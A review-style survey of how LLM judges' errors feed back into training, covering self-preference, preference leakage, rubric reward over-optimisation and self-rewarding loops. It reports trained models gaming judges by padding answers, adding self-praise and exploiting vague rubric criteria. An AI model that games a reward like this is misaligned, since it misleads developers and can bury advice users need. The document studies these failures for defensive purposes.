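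The design could easily have missed an effect. Claude wrote all of the fine-tuning data in every condition, so the share of related data, which drove leakage in the earlier experiment, never changed. Even the smallest run trained on 900 of Claude's examples, which may be enough for a model to learn Claude's style completely. No student was trained on another generator's text, so the experiment had no comparison group.

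*RankJudge* (2026) trained no student models, but it found that two judges ranked higher on text they had generated themselves. It ranks 21 judges by how well they judge pairs of synthetic conversations. GPT-5.5 ranked second on the pairs it generated and seventh on those generated by Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 ranked third on its own pairs and eleventh on GPT-5.5's. The paper calls this self-preference, although one model generates each set of pairs, so the judge isn't choosing its own text over another model's. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first on both sets.

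So the source of a text still affected how judges performed in 2026. It is an open question whether a student trained on that text would gain as much as the Mistral and Qwen students did, and the 23.6% is best treated as a measurement of two particular judges from 2024.

### What scores carry without any text

In the shop's actual project, the model doesn't learn from any text the judge writes. In one experiment of this kind, Li and colleagues first fine-tuned Mistral on human-written data. They then had GPT-4o and Gemini each choose the better of two responses to each prompt, and trained a separate student on each judge's choices with DPO.

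The average leakage score was 5.2% for training on preference labels, 23.6% for imitation, and −2.7% when four of a generator's examples were put in the prompt without any training. It makes sense that imitation leaked much more than preference labels, because a written answer gives the student a few hundred words of the generator's style to learn from, while a label gives it only a choice between two texts. But the 5.2% comes from one pair of judges and one base model, and it may not hold for longer or more aggressive optimisation against the same judge.

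Kim and Choi (2026) tested an extreme case in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*. They trained two small student models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, to write lists of invented words or of numbers such as 4.27. The judge was the student's own base model, given a preference for one animal by fine-tuning or by a prompt beginning "You love elephants." Its score for each list was the reward in GRPO, with eight lists per group. Lists containing the animals' names received the lowest reward in their group, and the number lists could not contain letters.

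For every run, the researchers trained a twin from the same starting weights, using a judge that preferred a different animal. After 80 steps, they compared the probabilities the twins gave to the two animals' names when answering preference questions. There were 48 combinations of student, judge, list type and animal pair, two of which failed a validity check before training. In 17 of the other 46, the twins' preferences differed in the direction of their judges' preferences by more than chance would explain, after correcting for the number of tests. Another combination fell just short of that threshold, and six of the 17 that met it used lists containing only numbers.

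A model told that it loves a certain animal also develops a slight preference for larger or smaller numbers. With invented words, it leans towards letters from the animal's name. GRPO rewards a list for scoring higher than the others in its group, so small differences in the judge's scores can change which lists the student learns to write. Whether learning to write those lists also makes the student more likely to name the animal depends on how its weights connect the two, and in some combinations the student became less likely to name it.

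As a check, Kim and Choi gave both twins the average of the two judges' scores, and the difference between the twins disappeared. This helps rule out an artefact of the set-up, but twins with identical rewards were very unlikely to drift apart in a consistent direction anyway.

The null results matter as much as the positive ones:

- In 28 of the 46 combinations, the study did not establish any transfer.
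- Where transfer occurred, it was small. A typical shift changed the relative likelihood of the two animal names by about 7%.
- The animals that students actually named in free answers moved in only two combinations, and the evidence for this was weak after correction for the number of tests.
- With a judge from the other model family, no combination met the criterion. Nor did any of the 16 tests with larger judges, including those from the student's own family.

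The researchers then replaced the animal preferences with preferences for rude, harsh or persuasive answers, and tested 12 combinations. By the last step, transfer was present in six, but in two of those the student had moved away from the judge's preference. Where the students' choices between answers moved towards the judge's preference, they shifted by at most one percentage point.

An ordinary LLM judge transmits this kind of signal less well. Kim and Choi scored each list by its log-likelihood, a measure of how probable the text is under the judge model, instead of asking the judge for a rating. Log-likelihood can separate almost any two lists. The preference still transferred when they replaced the scores with ranks, so the order within the group is enough. A judge that gives marks from 1 to 10 would tie many of the lists and probably lose most of such a faint preference. Developers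 also commonly use a judge larger than the model they are training, and the study detected no transfer with larger judges. For the shop, a judge's preference for bulleted lists is a much bigger worry than a hidden preference for elephants.

### A judge's preference for its own writing

Preference leakage would hardly arise if judges did not favor text like their own. This self-preference is therefore one source of judge-specific error, the B in J = Q + B.

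Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles and then judge the summaries. The models tended to favour their own summaries over those written by the other models and by people. GPT-4 picked out its own summary 73.5% of the time. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 articles to recognise their own summaries raised their accuracy above 90%. The fine-tuned models that were better at recognising their own summaries also preferred them more strongly.

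Panickssery and colleagues suspected that recognition causes the preference. Models fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the number of vowels, showed the same linear relationship between the two. When the researchers swapped the labels naming each summary's author, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched their preference to the summary wrongly labelled as theirs, but only on one of the two news datasets. The researchers accept that these results don't prove causation. Recognition can't be the whole explanation, since the judges in the leakage experiment favoured students they couldn't identify. DeShong and colleagues point to later work that links self-preference to how familiar a text is to the judge, which would explain both findings.

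### Are the favoured answers simply better?

A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better, in which case its score contains no error. Counting how often a judge picks its own answers can't show whether they are better.

One way around this problem is to have two models judge the same contest. In Panickssery and colleagues' data, the shares of cases in which each model preferred its own summaries to the other's added up to more than 1. For example, if GPT-4 gives its own summaries 0.7 against GPT-3.5's, and GPT-3.5 gives its own 0.6 (invented figures), they can't both be right. The same is true of the win rates of 55.1% and 63.2% in the leakage experiment. In both cases, the numbers show that at least one judge is wrong, but not which.

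Another approach uses outside judges to hold quality constant. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) used GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 as its standard of quality, and found that both the style of the responses and a judge's post-training data affect self-preference. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to 20 models. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every model's answers to 100 questions from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 of each other. Each model then compared its own answers with equally good ones by other models, in both orders. The study measured self-preference as the rate at which a model chose its own answer both times, minus the rate at which it chose a designated answer when both were by other models.

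LongCat-Flash-Chat chose itself in 74.1% of such pairs against a baseline of 43.4%, a self-preference of 0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose itself in 19.3% against a baseline of 42.2%, a self-preference of −0.229. In all, eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured others and three were close to neutral. Six of the eight self-favouring models could reliably tell good answers from clearly worse ones, so being a capable judge did not prevent self-preference. Having the judge choose a winner separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity reduced the bias by an average of 31.5% in the four models tested.

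Two features of the method limit what these figures mean. First, equal quality was judged by two other LLMs, whose scores correlated at only 0.658, though human groupings of the harder cases agreed with theirs 79.8% of the time. Second, the baseline corrects for less than Yang and colleagues suggest. It counts each pair of outside answers in both directions, so it comes to about half the rate at which the judge reaches a consistent verdict. This adjusts for the judge's indecision but not for the kinds of answers it likes, so a judge that likes long answers and also writes them would still appear to prefer itself.

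For a developer worried about circularity, it is fairly harmless to confuse a judge's preference for long answers with a preference for its own text. If the judge writes long answers and favors them, a student trained on its text learns to write long answers too, and the judge scores them too highly whether or not it also favors its own text.

Yang and colleagues' results also mean that one cannot assume the error always inflates the score. If the shop trained its model on Claude Sonnet 4.5's replies, and the model inherited the features that Sonnet 4.5 marks down in its own writing, grading with Sonnet 4.5 could understate the improvement.

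## What happens when a judge's score is the reward

A judge's errors can enter the model only once when it selects text for a fixed training set, but in reinforcement learning they can enter in each of hundreds of rounds. If the judge gives higher scores to answers with a particular habit, that habit can spread from one answer in a hundred at the start of training to most answers by the end.

The answers usually get better at first, but with enough training against an imperfect judge, their quality can fall while the judge's score keeps rising. This is over-optimisation, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines as a regime in which raising the proxy reward strictly lowers the true one. It notes that the same rise and fall occurs with methods such as DPO, which use no separate reward model.

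### Two scores that diverge

Researchers can't observe quality directly, so they track two scores during training: a proxy score from the training judge, and a reference score from a stronger or independent judge whose scores are never used to reward the model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used one large reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller proxy models on its preferences. The "true" score that eventually fell was the large model's score.

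Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found the same pattern with an LLM judge and rubrics. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions with GRPO, using gpt-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, the model answered the 1,000 questions of HealthBench-Hard, and both gpt-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers against the physicians' criteria. Claude's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while gpt-4o-mini's climbed to 72%. The gap between the two scores widened from 29 points to 44. Meanwhile, gpt-4o-mini was giving the model about 98% on the training questions.

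The gap widened mostly because the proxy score rose. Between steps 400 and 600 the reference score averaged 28.2%, only three points below its peak. In a second experiment, on science questions, the reference score fell much more steeply, from 67.5% to about 46%. By then every answer was hitting the length limit.

The size of the gap at any one time proves little, because Claude might score every answer 29 points lower than gpt-4o-mini does. But as Yang and colleagues argue, a fixed bias in either judge can't make one judge's scores fall while the other's rise.

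A widening gap between the proxy and reference scores is weaker evidence when both scores are rising. If the reference judge always gave half the proxy judge's score, a rise in the proxy score from 40 to 70 would widen the gap from 20 points to 35, even though both judges agreed that the model had improved. A fall in the reference score while the proxy score rises also rules out this explanation.

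A drop in the reference judge's score doesn't prove that the answers got worse, because the judge's errors may change as the model's writing changes. If Claude, the reference judge, undervalues long answers and training makes the answers longer, its score will drop even if the longer answers would serve patients better. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, so they also examined the individual verdicts and the text. At step 600, gpt-4o-mini accepted and Claude rejected 41.5% of the medical criteria, while the reverse happened for only 2.5%. An overly strict reference judge would produce the same imbalance. The text is better evidence that the answers got worse, because the late answers consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists.

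### How much of the new credit is undeserved

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues tracked individual rubric criteria during training to measure how much of the rise in the proxy score reflected real improvement. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in four runs, on either medical or science questions and with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B), keeping all other settings the same. They compared the judges with a panel of three models from different developers (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). On answers the model gave before this training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong judge agreed on 92% of each.

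Every 25 steps, the training judge and the panel graded the model's answers to 300 test questions. The researchers took the criteria that the training judge credited at this check but not at the one before, and worked out what share of them, by weight, the whole panel rejected:

exploitation rate = Σ w·N·J / Σ w·N

Here w is a criterion's weight, N is 1 if the training judge has newly credited it and 0 otherwise, and J is 1 if all three panel judges reject it and 0 otherwise.

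Suppose the shop's model used to meet none of the three kettle criteria, and the training judge now credits all of them: the free repair (weight 1.0), how to send the kettle back (0.7) and how long it takes (0.3). On how to send the kettle back, the answer says only "just send it back to us", and all three panel judges reject that criterion. The exploitation rate is 0.7 / 2.0 = 35%. If even one panel judge had accepted the criterion, the rate would be zero.

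| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | stayed at 15–21% | stayed at 19–28% |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, the panel unanimously rejected nearly two-thirds of the new credit. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise of about 25 points.

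A rise in the share of new credits that are wrong matters more than the starting level. A model's answers vary between samplings, and the judge's mistakes vary with them, so some wrong credits will be new at every check even if training has taught the model nothing. That could explain much of the strong judge's share, which stayed flat at 15% to 28%. The share can also rise because there are fewer genuine gains, not more false ones. Under the weak judge, though, the proxy score kept rising after the panel's score had levelled off, so undeserved credit must have been increasing too.

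Training with the weak judge still improved the model. On medical questions, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to a peak of 0.38 and was 0.36 near the end. The HealthBench score, graded by GPT-4.1, similarly rose from 0.214 before training to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 at step 450. The model trained with the strong judge had reached 0.316 by then. A developer who relied on GPT-4o-mini's score would have correctly concluded that training helped overall, but would not have seen that the later part didn't help.

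Neither judge's results were alarming in a conventional validation. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts per field, using macro-F1, a measure of agreement that gives passes and fails equal weight. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, and GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 and 80.1. GPT-4o-mini was 4 to 6 points lower on these fixed answers, but it gave about seven times as many undeserved credits in training.

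The panel's members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, so they were no closer to the experts than the strong training judge was. Mahmoud and colleagues call their exploitation rates lower bounds because a credit counts as wrong only if every panel member rejects it. This seems too confident for the strong-judge runs, since the panel may well have rejected some credits that were deserved.

Across the four runs the researchers collected 53,447 undeserved credits, which fell into three groups of similar size. The kettle examples are invented.

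- **Part of a criterion counted as the whole (36.0%).** The rubric asks for both repair and replacement, and the answer mentions only repair.
- **Something implied counted as stated (34.6%).** The rubric asks the answer to say that the shop pays the postage. The answer calls the return "hassle-free", and the judge infers the rest.
- **Loose matching (29.4%).** The rubric asks for the length of this kettle's guarantee, and the answer talks about guarantees in general.

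The proportions barely changed during training and barely differed between the two fields or the two judges. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign that the errors come from the difficulty of checking rubrics rather than from one model's blind spots. If so, a second judge is likely to repeat some of the first one's mistakes. But GPT-5.4 described each case in one sentence and a smaller version of it sorted the cases, which may have made them look more alike than they were.

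### When the rubric is at fault

A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward worse answers. Mahmoud and colleagues had their panel compare the final model from the strong-judge medical run with the model before training, on 500 questions. With the rubric in front of them, the three judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. Without it, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. Their average ratings without the rubric, from 1 to 7, were:

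| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% rewarded it for being correct or leaving something out. It is easier to list what an answer should include than every way it can go wrong. During training, the average answer grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. The share of "contains" criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

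Changing the judge did not remove the circularity here. The panel had no part in training, but its scores still showed the gain when it used the shared rubric. The error was in the rubric, so it affected every judge that used it.

The judges without the rubric still had a prompt listing the qualities to score, with instructions to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That instruction penalizes exactly the style the trained model had learned. No people took part in the comparison. On HealthBench questions, whose rubrics give 22.5% of their weight to correctness and to avoiding unwanted content, the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points, compared with 1.02.

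*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) finds the same reversal in medicine but attributes much of it to adding up the criteria. When a reward is a weighted sum, points for easy criteria make up for missing an essential one. In the kettle rubric, an answer that explains how to send the kettle back and how long it takes, but never mentions the free repair, scores (0.7 + 0.3) / 2.0 = 0.5. An answer that mentions only the free repair also scores 0.5.

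The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on a reward of this kind. Its score on HealthBench's question-specific rubrics rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on a separate set of physicians' criteria not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was that the advice to seek care should not be buried in text.

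The researchers then grouped the same criteria, without rewording them, so that a group counted only if the answer met every criterion in it. The score on the physicians' criteria recovered to 34.9, whereas making the answers 42% shorter raised it only to 27.1. How the criteria are added up therefore matters, although grouping recovered only about a third of the loss.

The reversal isn't universal. When two judges compared answers without a rubric, both preferred the untrained model in medicine and the trained one in dialogue and writing. In science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model in 1.2% of comparisons and GPT-5.6-luna chose it in 90.3%, so whether training appeared to help or harm depended on the judge. A judge's relation to the training judge also affected the result. On the medical answers, a judge from the same family as the training judge recorded a smaller loss on the physicians'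 criteria than DeepSeek-V4-Pro did.

### Noticing and slowing the decline

Three frontier models grading every criterion at every check cost a lot of money. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a warning sign that needs no outside judge, which they call the self-internalisation gap. They put the rubric into the model's own prompt and sample ten answers to each question. Then they measure how probable the model finds each of those answers without the rubric in the prompt, and how probable it finds them with it:

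Δ = average of (log-probability without the rubric − log-probability with it), per token.

The gap is normally negative. It moves towards zero as the model learns to write without the rubric what it would have written with it. In the four runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's score was 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The training judge's score peaked at or near the last check in every run, so under the weak judge it never indicated that training should stop.

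In the same experiment, with the rubric in its prompt, the model scored 0.75 from the panel on medical questions before any training. During training with the weak judge, it never scored above 0.38 without the rubric. The gap measures progress towards answers written for the rubric, so it is of little use for detecting a bad rubric.

Yang and colleagues tried to slow the decline by changing the reward. At each training step, their method leaves a new random share of a rubric's criteria out of the score, keeping at least three. Every answer in a GRPO group is scored on the same reduced rubric, so the comparison between them stays fair. The judge still grades all the criteria in one call, so the method requires no extra judging.

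With dropout, a shortcut no longer earns its reward every time. This can't fully explain the effect, because worthwhile criteria drop out just as often, but dropout also gives a noisier push towards answers that depend on one criterion than towards answers that are better all round. Suppose one answer leads its group by 4 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of four. If each criterion has a 50% chance of counting, both answers lead by 2 points on average, but the first answer's lead is always either 4 or 0, while the second's is usually between 1 and 3. Yang and colleagues offer this only as an intuition.

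Between steps 400 and 600, dropping about half the criteria raised the average reference score from 28.2% to 30.1% on HealthBench-Hard and from 50.4% to 57.4% on the science questions. The peak on HealthBench-Hard was almost the same with dropout (31.5%) as without it (31.2%), so dropout helped by reducing the later decline. On the science questions, the reference score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none.

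Nearly all of these figures come from single training runs. The exception is a 4-billion-parameter model that the researchers trained twice on medical questions with half the criteria dropped. Those two runs averaged 26.2% and 23.1%, and the run with no criteria dropped averaged 23.2%. The two-point gain on HealthBench-Hard could therefore be luck, but the seven-point gain in science is less likely to be.

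Dropout also leaves the criteria themselves as they were. *RubricArmor* (2026) takes a complementary approach and repairs a rubric's defects before training begins.

### Which errors a model finds

In ordinary training, a judge has many errors at once and nobody knows the true quality of the answers. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built a testbed called CHERRL, described in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, in which they add a known error to the reward. One judge scores the answer normally. A second checks for a chosen feature, such as certain words or self-praise, and adds a bonus of 0.5 to that score if it finds it. The total is the reward. In the equation J = Q + B, B is therefore known, but Q is still approximated by an LLM judge's score.

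Researchers trained Qwen3-4B with a reward that added a bonus for a trait such as self-praise to the judge's score. They tested four of these biases on two datasets. In six of the eight runs, the model learned to collect the bonus, and its total reward kept climbing while the normal judge's score levelled off or fell. On HealthBench, the model trained with a bonus for self-praise scored 36.1, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after the same training without the bonus. However, some of the models that learned to collect the bonus lost almost nothing on Arena-Hard, where a judge not used in the training compares answers.

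Some models found the bonus much sooner than others. On medical questions, friendly closing phrases took hold by about step 68, but self-praise took until about step 460. Early in training, the friendly phrases were about as common in good answers as in bad ones, whereas self-praise was more common in bad ones. Across the six runs, Wang and colleagues found that models tended to exploit a feature sooner if it was more strongly associated with good answers at the start. This makes the problem harder for a developer to notice, because the judge's errors that models exploit first tend to be the ones that look most like good work.

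Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict before training which flaw a model would exploit first. They multiplied how often the starting model produces a pattern by how often the judge wrongly accepts it, and called the product the pattern's exposure. Suppose the shop's judge wrongly rewards 90% of answers that cite an invented law, but the model writes only one such answer in a thousand. That pattern's exposure is 0.0009. If the judge also wrongly rewards 30% of answers with a warm opening, and half the answers have one, that pattern's exposure is 0.15. The model is therefore more likely to exploit the warm opening first, even though the judge is much worse at spotting invented laws.

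Lyu and colleagues tested the idea on maths problems, where judges compared the model's answers with known solutions. The judges had crude flaws, such as accepting a single bracket or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer. The model exploited a flaw in 12 of 36 runs. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 of those runs, but the highest judge error rate in only six. All 12 runs used hard problems. On these, an answer that fools the judge is often the only one rewarded in its group, so GRPO pushes the model strongly towards it.

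The experiment used one small model, with 1.5 billion parameters. Only 19 of 174,760 ordinary responses contained any of the patterns, so Lyu and colleagues had to plant them through fine-tuning. Exposure also changes during training. In several runs, a second pattern, which the judge accepted more readily than the first, spread later, and in some of those runs it had replaced the first by the end.

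## When the model being trained is itself a judge

Developers also train new judges on existing judges' verdicts, and must then evaluate the new judges. If they measure how often a new judge agrees with the judge it learned from, the source judge's errors count as correct answers in both training and testing, whereas for a customer-advice model a judge's errors inflate the grade.

### Three arrangements

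> A judge that learns from its own verdicts: judge → verdicts on pairs of answers → a selection of those verdicts → the same judge, retrained
>
> A judge distilled from a stronger one: strong judge → scores for many answers → a smaller judge that learns to give the same scores
>
> A model that both answers and judges: model → several answers → the model's own scores for them → pairs of best and worst → the same model, retrained

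Distillation, which trains one model to reproduce another's outputs, normally passes errors on once, from the strong judge to the small one. In the other two arrangements, the retrained model produces the data for the next round, so its errors can affect its own later training.

### Why agreement hides a shared error

Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023), in *JudgeLM*, distilled GPT-4 into judges of 7 to 33 billion parameters. GPT-4 scored pairs of answers to 105,000 questions, 100,000 for training and 5,000 for testing. JudgeLM agreed with GPT-4 more than 90% of the time, which the researchers compared with the 82% agreement between humans on MT-Bench. The two figures measure different things, because JudgeLM was trained on GPT-4's judgments, while people who agree have usually formed their opinions separately.

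Suppose a test has 100 pairs of answers, and one answer in each pair is better. The source judge picks the worse answer in 15 pairs. The new judge copies 12 of those errors and adds 3 of its own.

| | Source judge right | Source judge wrong |
|---|---|---|
| New judge right | 82 | 3 |
| New judge wrong | 3 | 12 |

The two judges agree on 82 + 12 = 94 pairs, but the new judge is right on only 82 + 3 = 85. A developer who has only the source's verdicts sees 94% agreement and can't tell that 12 of the agreements are shared mistakes. The three pairs that the new judge got right and the source got wrong lower the new judge's score. A perfect judge would score lower than the new judge, because it would agree with the source on just 85 pairs.

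The 94% agreement does show that the two judges' accuracies are within six points of each other. The new judge would be right on 79 pairs if it were wrong in all six disagreements, and on 91 if it were right in all six. Without separate evidence of how accurate the source is, we can infer little from this about the new judge's accuracy. More test questions with labels from the same source would only measure the agreement more precisely.

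Human labels solve this if people produce them independently. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (2024) lists four trained judges. PandaLM and Auto-J had human-labelled test sets, while JudgeLM and Prometheus had GPT-4 labels for both training and testing. Zhu and colleagues rechecked and re-annotated JudgeLM's test labels by hand, but their results table still gives GPT-4's annotations as the ground truth.

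Checking a judge's labels is also weaker than labelling from scratch. For *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of models' bias about international conflicts, annotators saw an earlier judge's assessments and agreed with 80.6% of 1,000 labels. The researchers warn that such labels inflate the measured agreement of any judge that resembles the earlier one.

### When several judges agree

*A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) points out that many models have learned from one another's outputs, so their agreement may reflect inherited habits of judgment. Comparing a new judge with several others may therefore be no safer than comparing it with its source.

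Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested whether making judges agree more with one another also brings them closer to human judgments. They changed only the rubric and trained none of the five judges, which were Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

1. An editor model, also Claude Opus 5.5, split each rubric into smaller criteria. For the medical data, the researchers used the official criteria as they stood.
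2. The judges applied the criteria to a development sample, and the researchers picked out those that caused the most disagreement.
3. The editor rewrote the selected criteria, using the judges' reasons and the cases that had divided them.
4. The judges scored a separate sample with the original rubric and with the edited one.

As a control, the editor also rewrote an equal number of criteria that had not been selected. The editing did not use human labels. The researchers fixed their hypotheses in advance. They extracted the human labels for the test sample only after sealing the rubrics, judge settings and choice of items.

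The clearest results came from SummEval, a set of news summaries rated by experts. Krippendorff's α measures how much the judges agree with each other, from 0 for chance to 1 for complete agreement, and Kendall's τ measures how much they agree with the experts.

| Rubric | Agreement among judges | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.577 | 0.501 |
| Rewritten where judges disagreed | 0.646 | 0.494 |
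| Rewritten elsewhere | 0.572 | 0.516 |

Agreement among the judges rose by 0.069 (95% interval 0.046 to 0.092), which is very unlikely to be due to chance. Agreement with the experts changed by −0.007 (interval −0.037 to 0.021). On medical conversations and on a set of chat dialogues, neither kind of agreement met the criteria the researchers had set in advance for an effect.

The kettle rubric shows how this can happen. If the judges disagree about whether "just send it back to us" explains how to return the kettle, the editor can settle the matter by writing that any mention of a return is enough. All five judges then accept the answer, even though it doesn't give the customer an address. The disagreement shows that the criterion is ambiguous, but not which reading people intended.

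A change in accuracy may have gone undetected, and consensus rose on only one of the three datasets. The editor also came from the same model family as three of the judges, which may have made its wording easier for them to agree on. Still, the SummEval result shows that consensus can grow without a detectable gain in accuracy. A developer who trains a new judge on such a panel's verdicts gets more consistent labels, but they may be no more accurate than before.

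### The self-training loops of 2024

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had a single model write answers and grade them. They started with Llama 2 70B.

1. They fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging, which they kept only if the scores matched human rankings.
2. A separate, fixed model wrote new prompts.
3. The model being trained wrote four answers to each prompt and scored each answer out of 5, three times over.
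4. The answers with the highest and lowest average scores became a preference pair, unless they tied.
5. DPO trained the model on the pairs, and the updated model went back to step 2.

Yuan and colleagues ran two rounds of DPO. With GPT-4 as the judge, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 9.9% to 20.4%. The researchers also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written which, and they too judged that the model had improved. But its answers more than doubled in length, and its scores fell on four of the five main benchmarks with fixed answers. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 60.3% to 57.7%. The researchers had expected little improvement on these benchmarks because the training prompts were largely unrelated to them.

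"Self-Rewarding Language Models" tested the model as a judge against human rankings kept out of training, which makes this part of the evaluation much less circular. The model ordered 65.1% of pairs correctly after fine-tuning on the human-written answers alone, 78.7% after judging examples matched to human rankings were added, and 81.7% after both rounds of DPO. The judging examples therefore added 13.6 points, and the self-training loop added 3.0. The paper acknowledges that using one language model for the training reward and another for the final evaluation needs more analysis than it provides.

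*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds a third role, in which the model judges its own judgments. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote seven answers to each prompt and judged each one 11 times. For the answer whose scores varied most, the model compared its written judgments in pairs and ranked them. The researchers then used DPO to train it to prefer the higher-scoring answers and, in the first two of four rounds, the higher-ranked judgments. To keep answers from getting longer, they used the shortest of the high-scoring answers as the preferred example and the longest of the low-scoring ones as the rejected example.

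| | Before the loop | After round 2 | After round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | 22.9% | 32.7% | 39.4% |
| Agreement with GPT-4 as a judge | 61.0% | 72.3% | 79.3% |
| Agreement with human rankings as a judge | 64.2% | 68.3% | 64.8% |

Agreement with GPT-4 kept rising while most of the gain in agreement with people disappeared. The two rows aren't fully comparable, because the human rankings cover answers written by people, while the GPT-4 row covers answers by the original Llama model. The model under test also chose the pairs for the GPT-4 row, so later versions may have chosen easier ones. On pairs that GPT-4 chose, agreement rose only from 56.5% to 59.5%.

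The model's scores drifted as well. The share of cases in which it preferred the judgment with the higher score rose from 63.0% before the loop to 97.7% after one round. Within two rounds, its average score for answers by the original Llama model rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, although that model had not changed.

A constant error cancels out of a comparison between two models only if the same judge scores both. Here the judge changes along with the model, so a developer who compared the scores each version gave its own answers would mistake increasingly lenient scoring for progress.

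In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) trained only a judge, using pairs of answers that they labelled as better or worse according to how they had produced them. A model answers a question, then invents a similar question and answers that one well. The second answer should be a bad answer to the original question. For example, if the original question comes from a customer with a broken kettle, the invented one might come from a customer who wants to return a working kettle because she dislikes the colour.

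The judge evaluates each pair 15 times. The researchers keep one piece of reasoning that reached the intended verdict, or drop the pair if none did. They then retrain the original model on the reasoning they kept and repeat the process. The label comes from how the pair was constructed, so training doesn't simply reinforce the judge's existing verdicts, but the label is wrong whenever the second answer happens to suit the original question.

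After five rounds, Llama-3-70B's accuracy on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with a designated better answer, had risen from 75.4% to 88.3%. Its agreement with human labels rose less, from 65.5% to 71.0% on the HelpSteer2 dataset and from 77.8% to 78.9% on MT-Bench. GPT-4 scored only 79.1% on MT-Bench, so there may have been little room to improve. Learning to tell a relevant answer from an irrelevant one is also probably poor practice for choosing between two sensible answers.

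### Later loops, and answers that can be checked

Researchers have since extended these methods. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) applies the loop to single steps of a mathematical solution, and *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) applies it to judges that assess images as well as text. In *Direct Judgement Preference Optimization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained judges on a much larger set of 680,000 examples. In *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (2026), a model learns to predict how a judge will score its answers, and the gains persisted when judges not used in training scored the answers. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, finds that many self-trained judges still depend on human input, through supervised fine-tuning at the start, prompts written by people or judging formats that people designed.

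A defender of self-training can reply that it works if something outside the loop determines which answers are correct. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) provides evidence both for this and for the danger of training a model on its own judgments. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered GSM8K problems in a format that suppressed its reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. It judged its own answers without seeing the known solutions, and DPO trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that matched the known solutions stayed at about 20%.

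In a control run, Zhou kept the same algorithm and data but rewarded the model for matching the known solution. Accuracy rose by 3 points, and the gap between the judge's pass rate and the true accuracy did not grow detectably.

A few known answers may be enough to keep a model accurate when it trains on its own evaluations. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model rewarded this way became more accurate at first, but with much longer training its accuracy collapsed while the reward kept climbing. Giving the evaluator the correct answer for 1% of prompts prevented the collapse. Checked answers can also improve a judge. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues used the GSM8K answer key to sort solutions into right and wrong, then built training pairs from them. Their judge's RewardBench accuracy rose from 75.4% to 79.3%.

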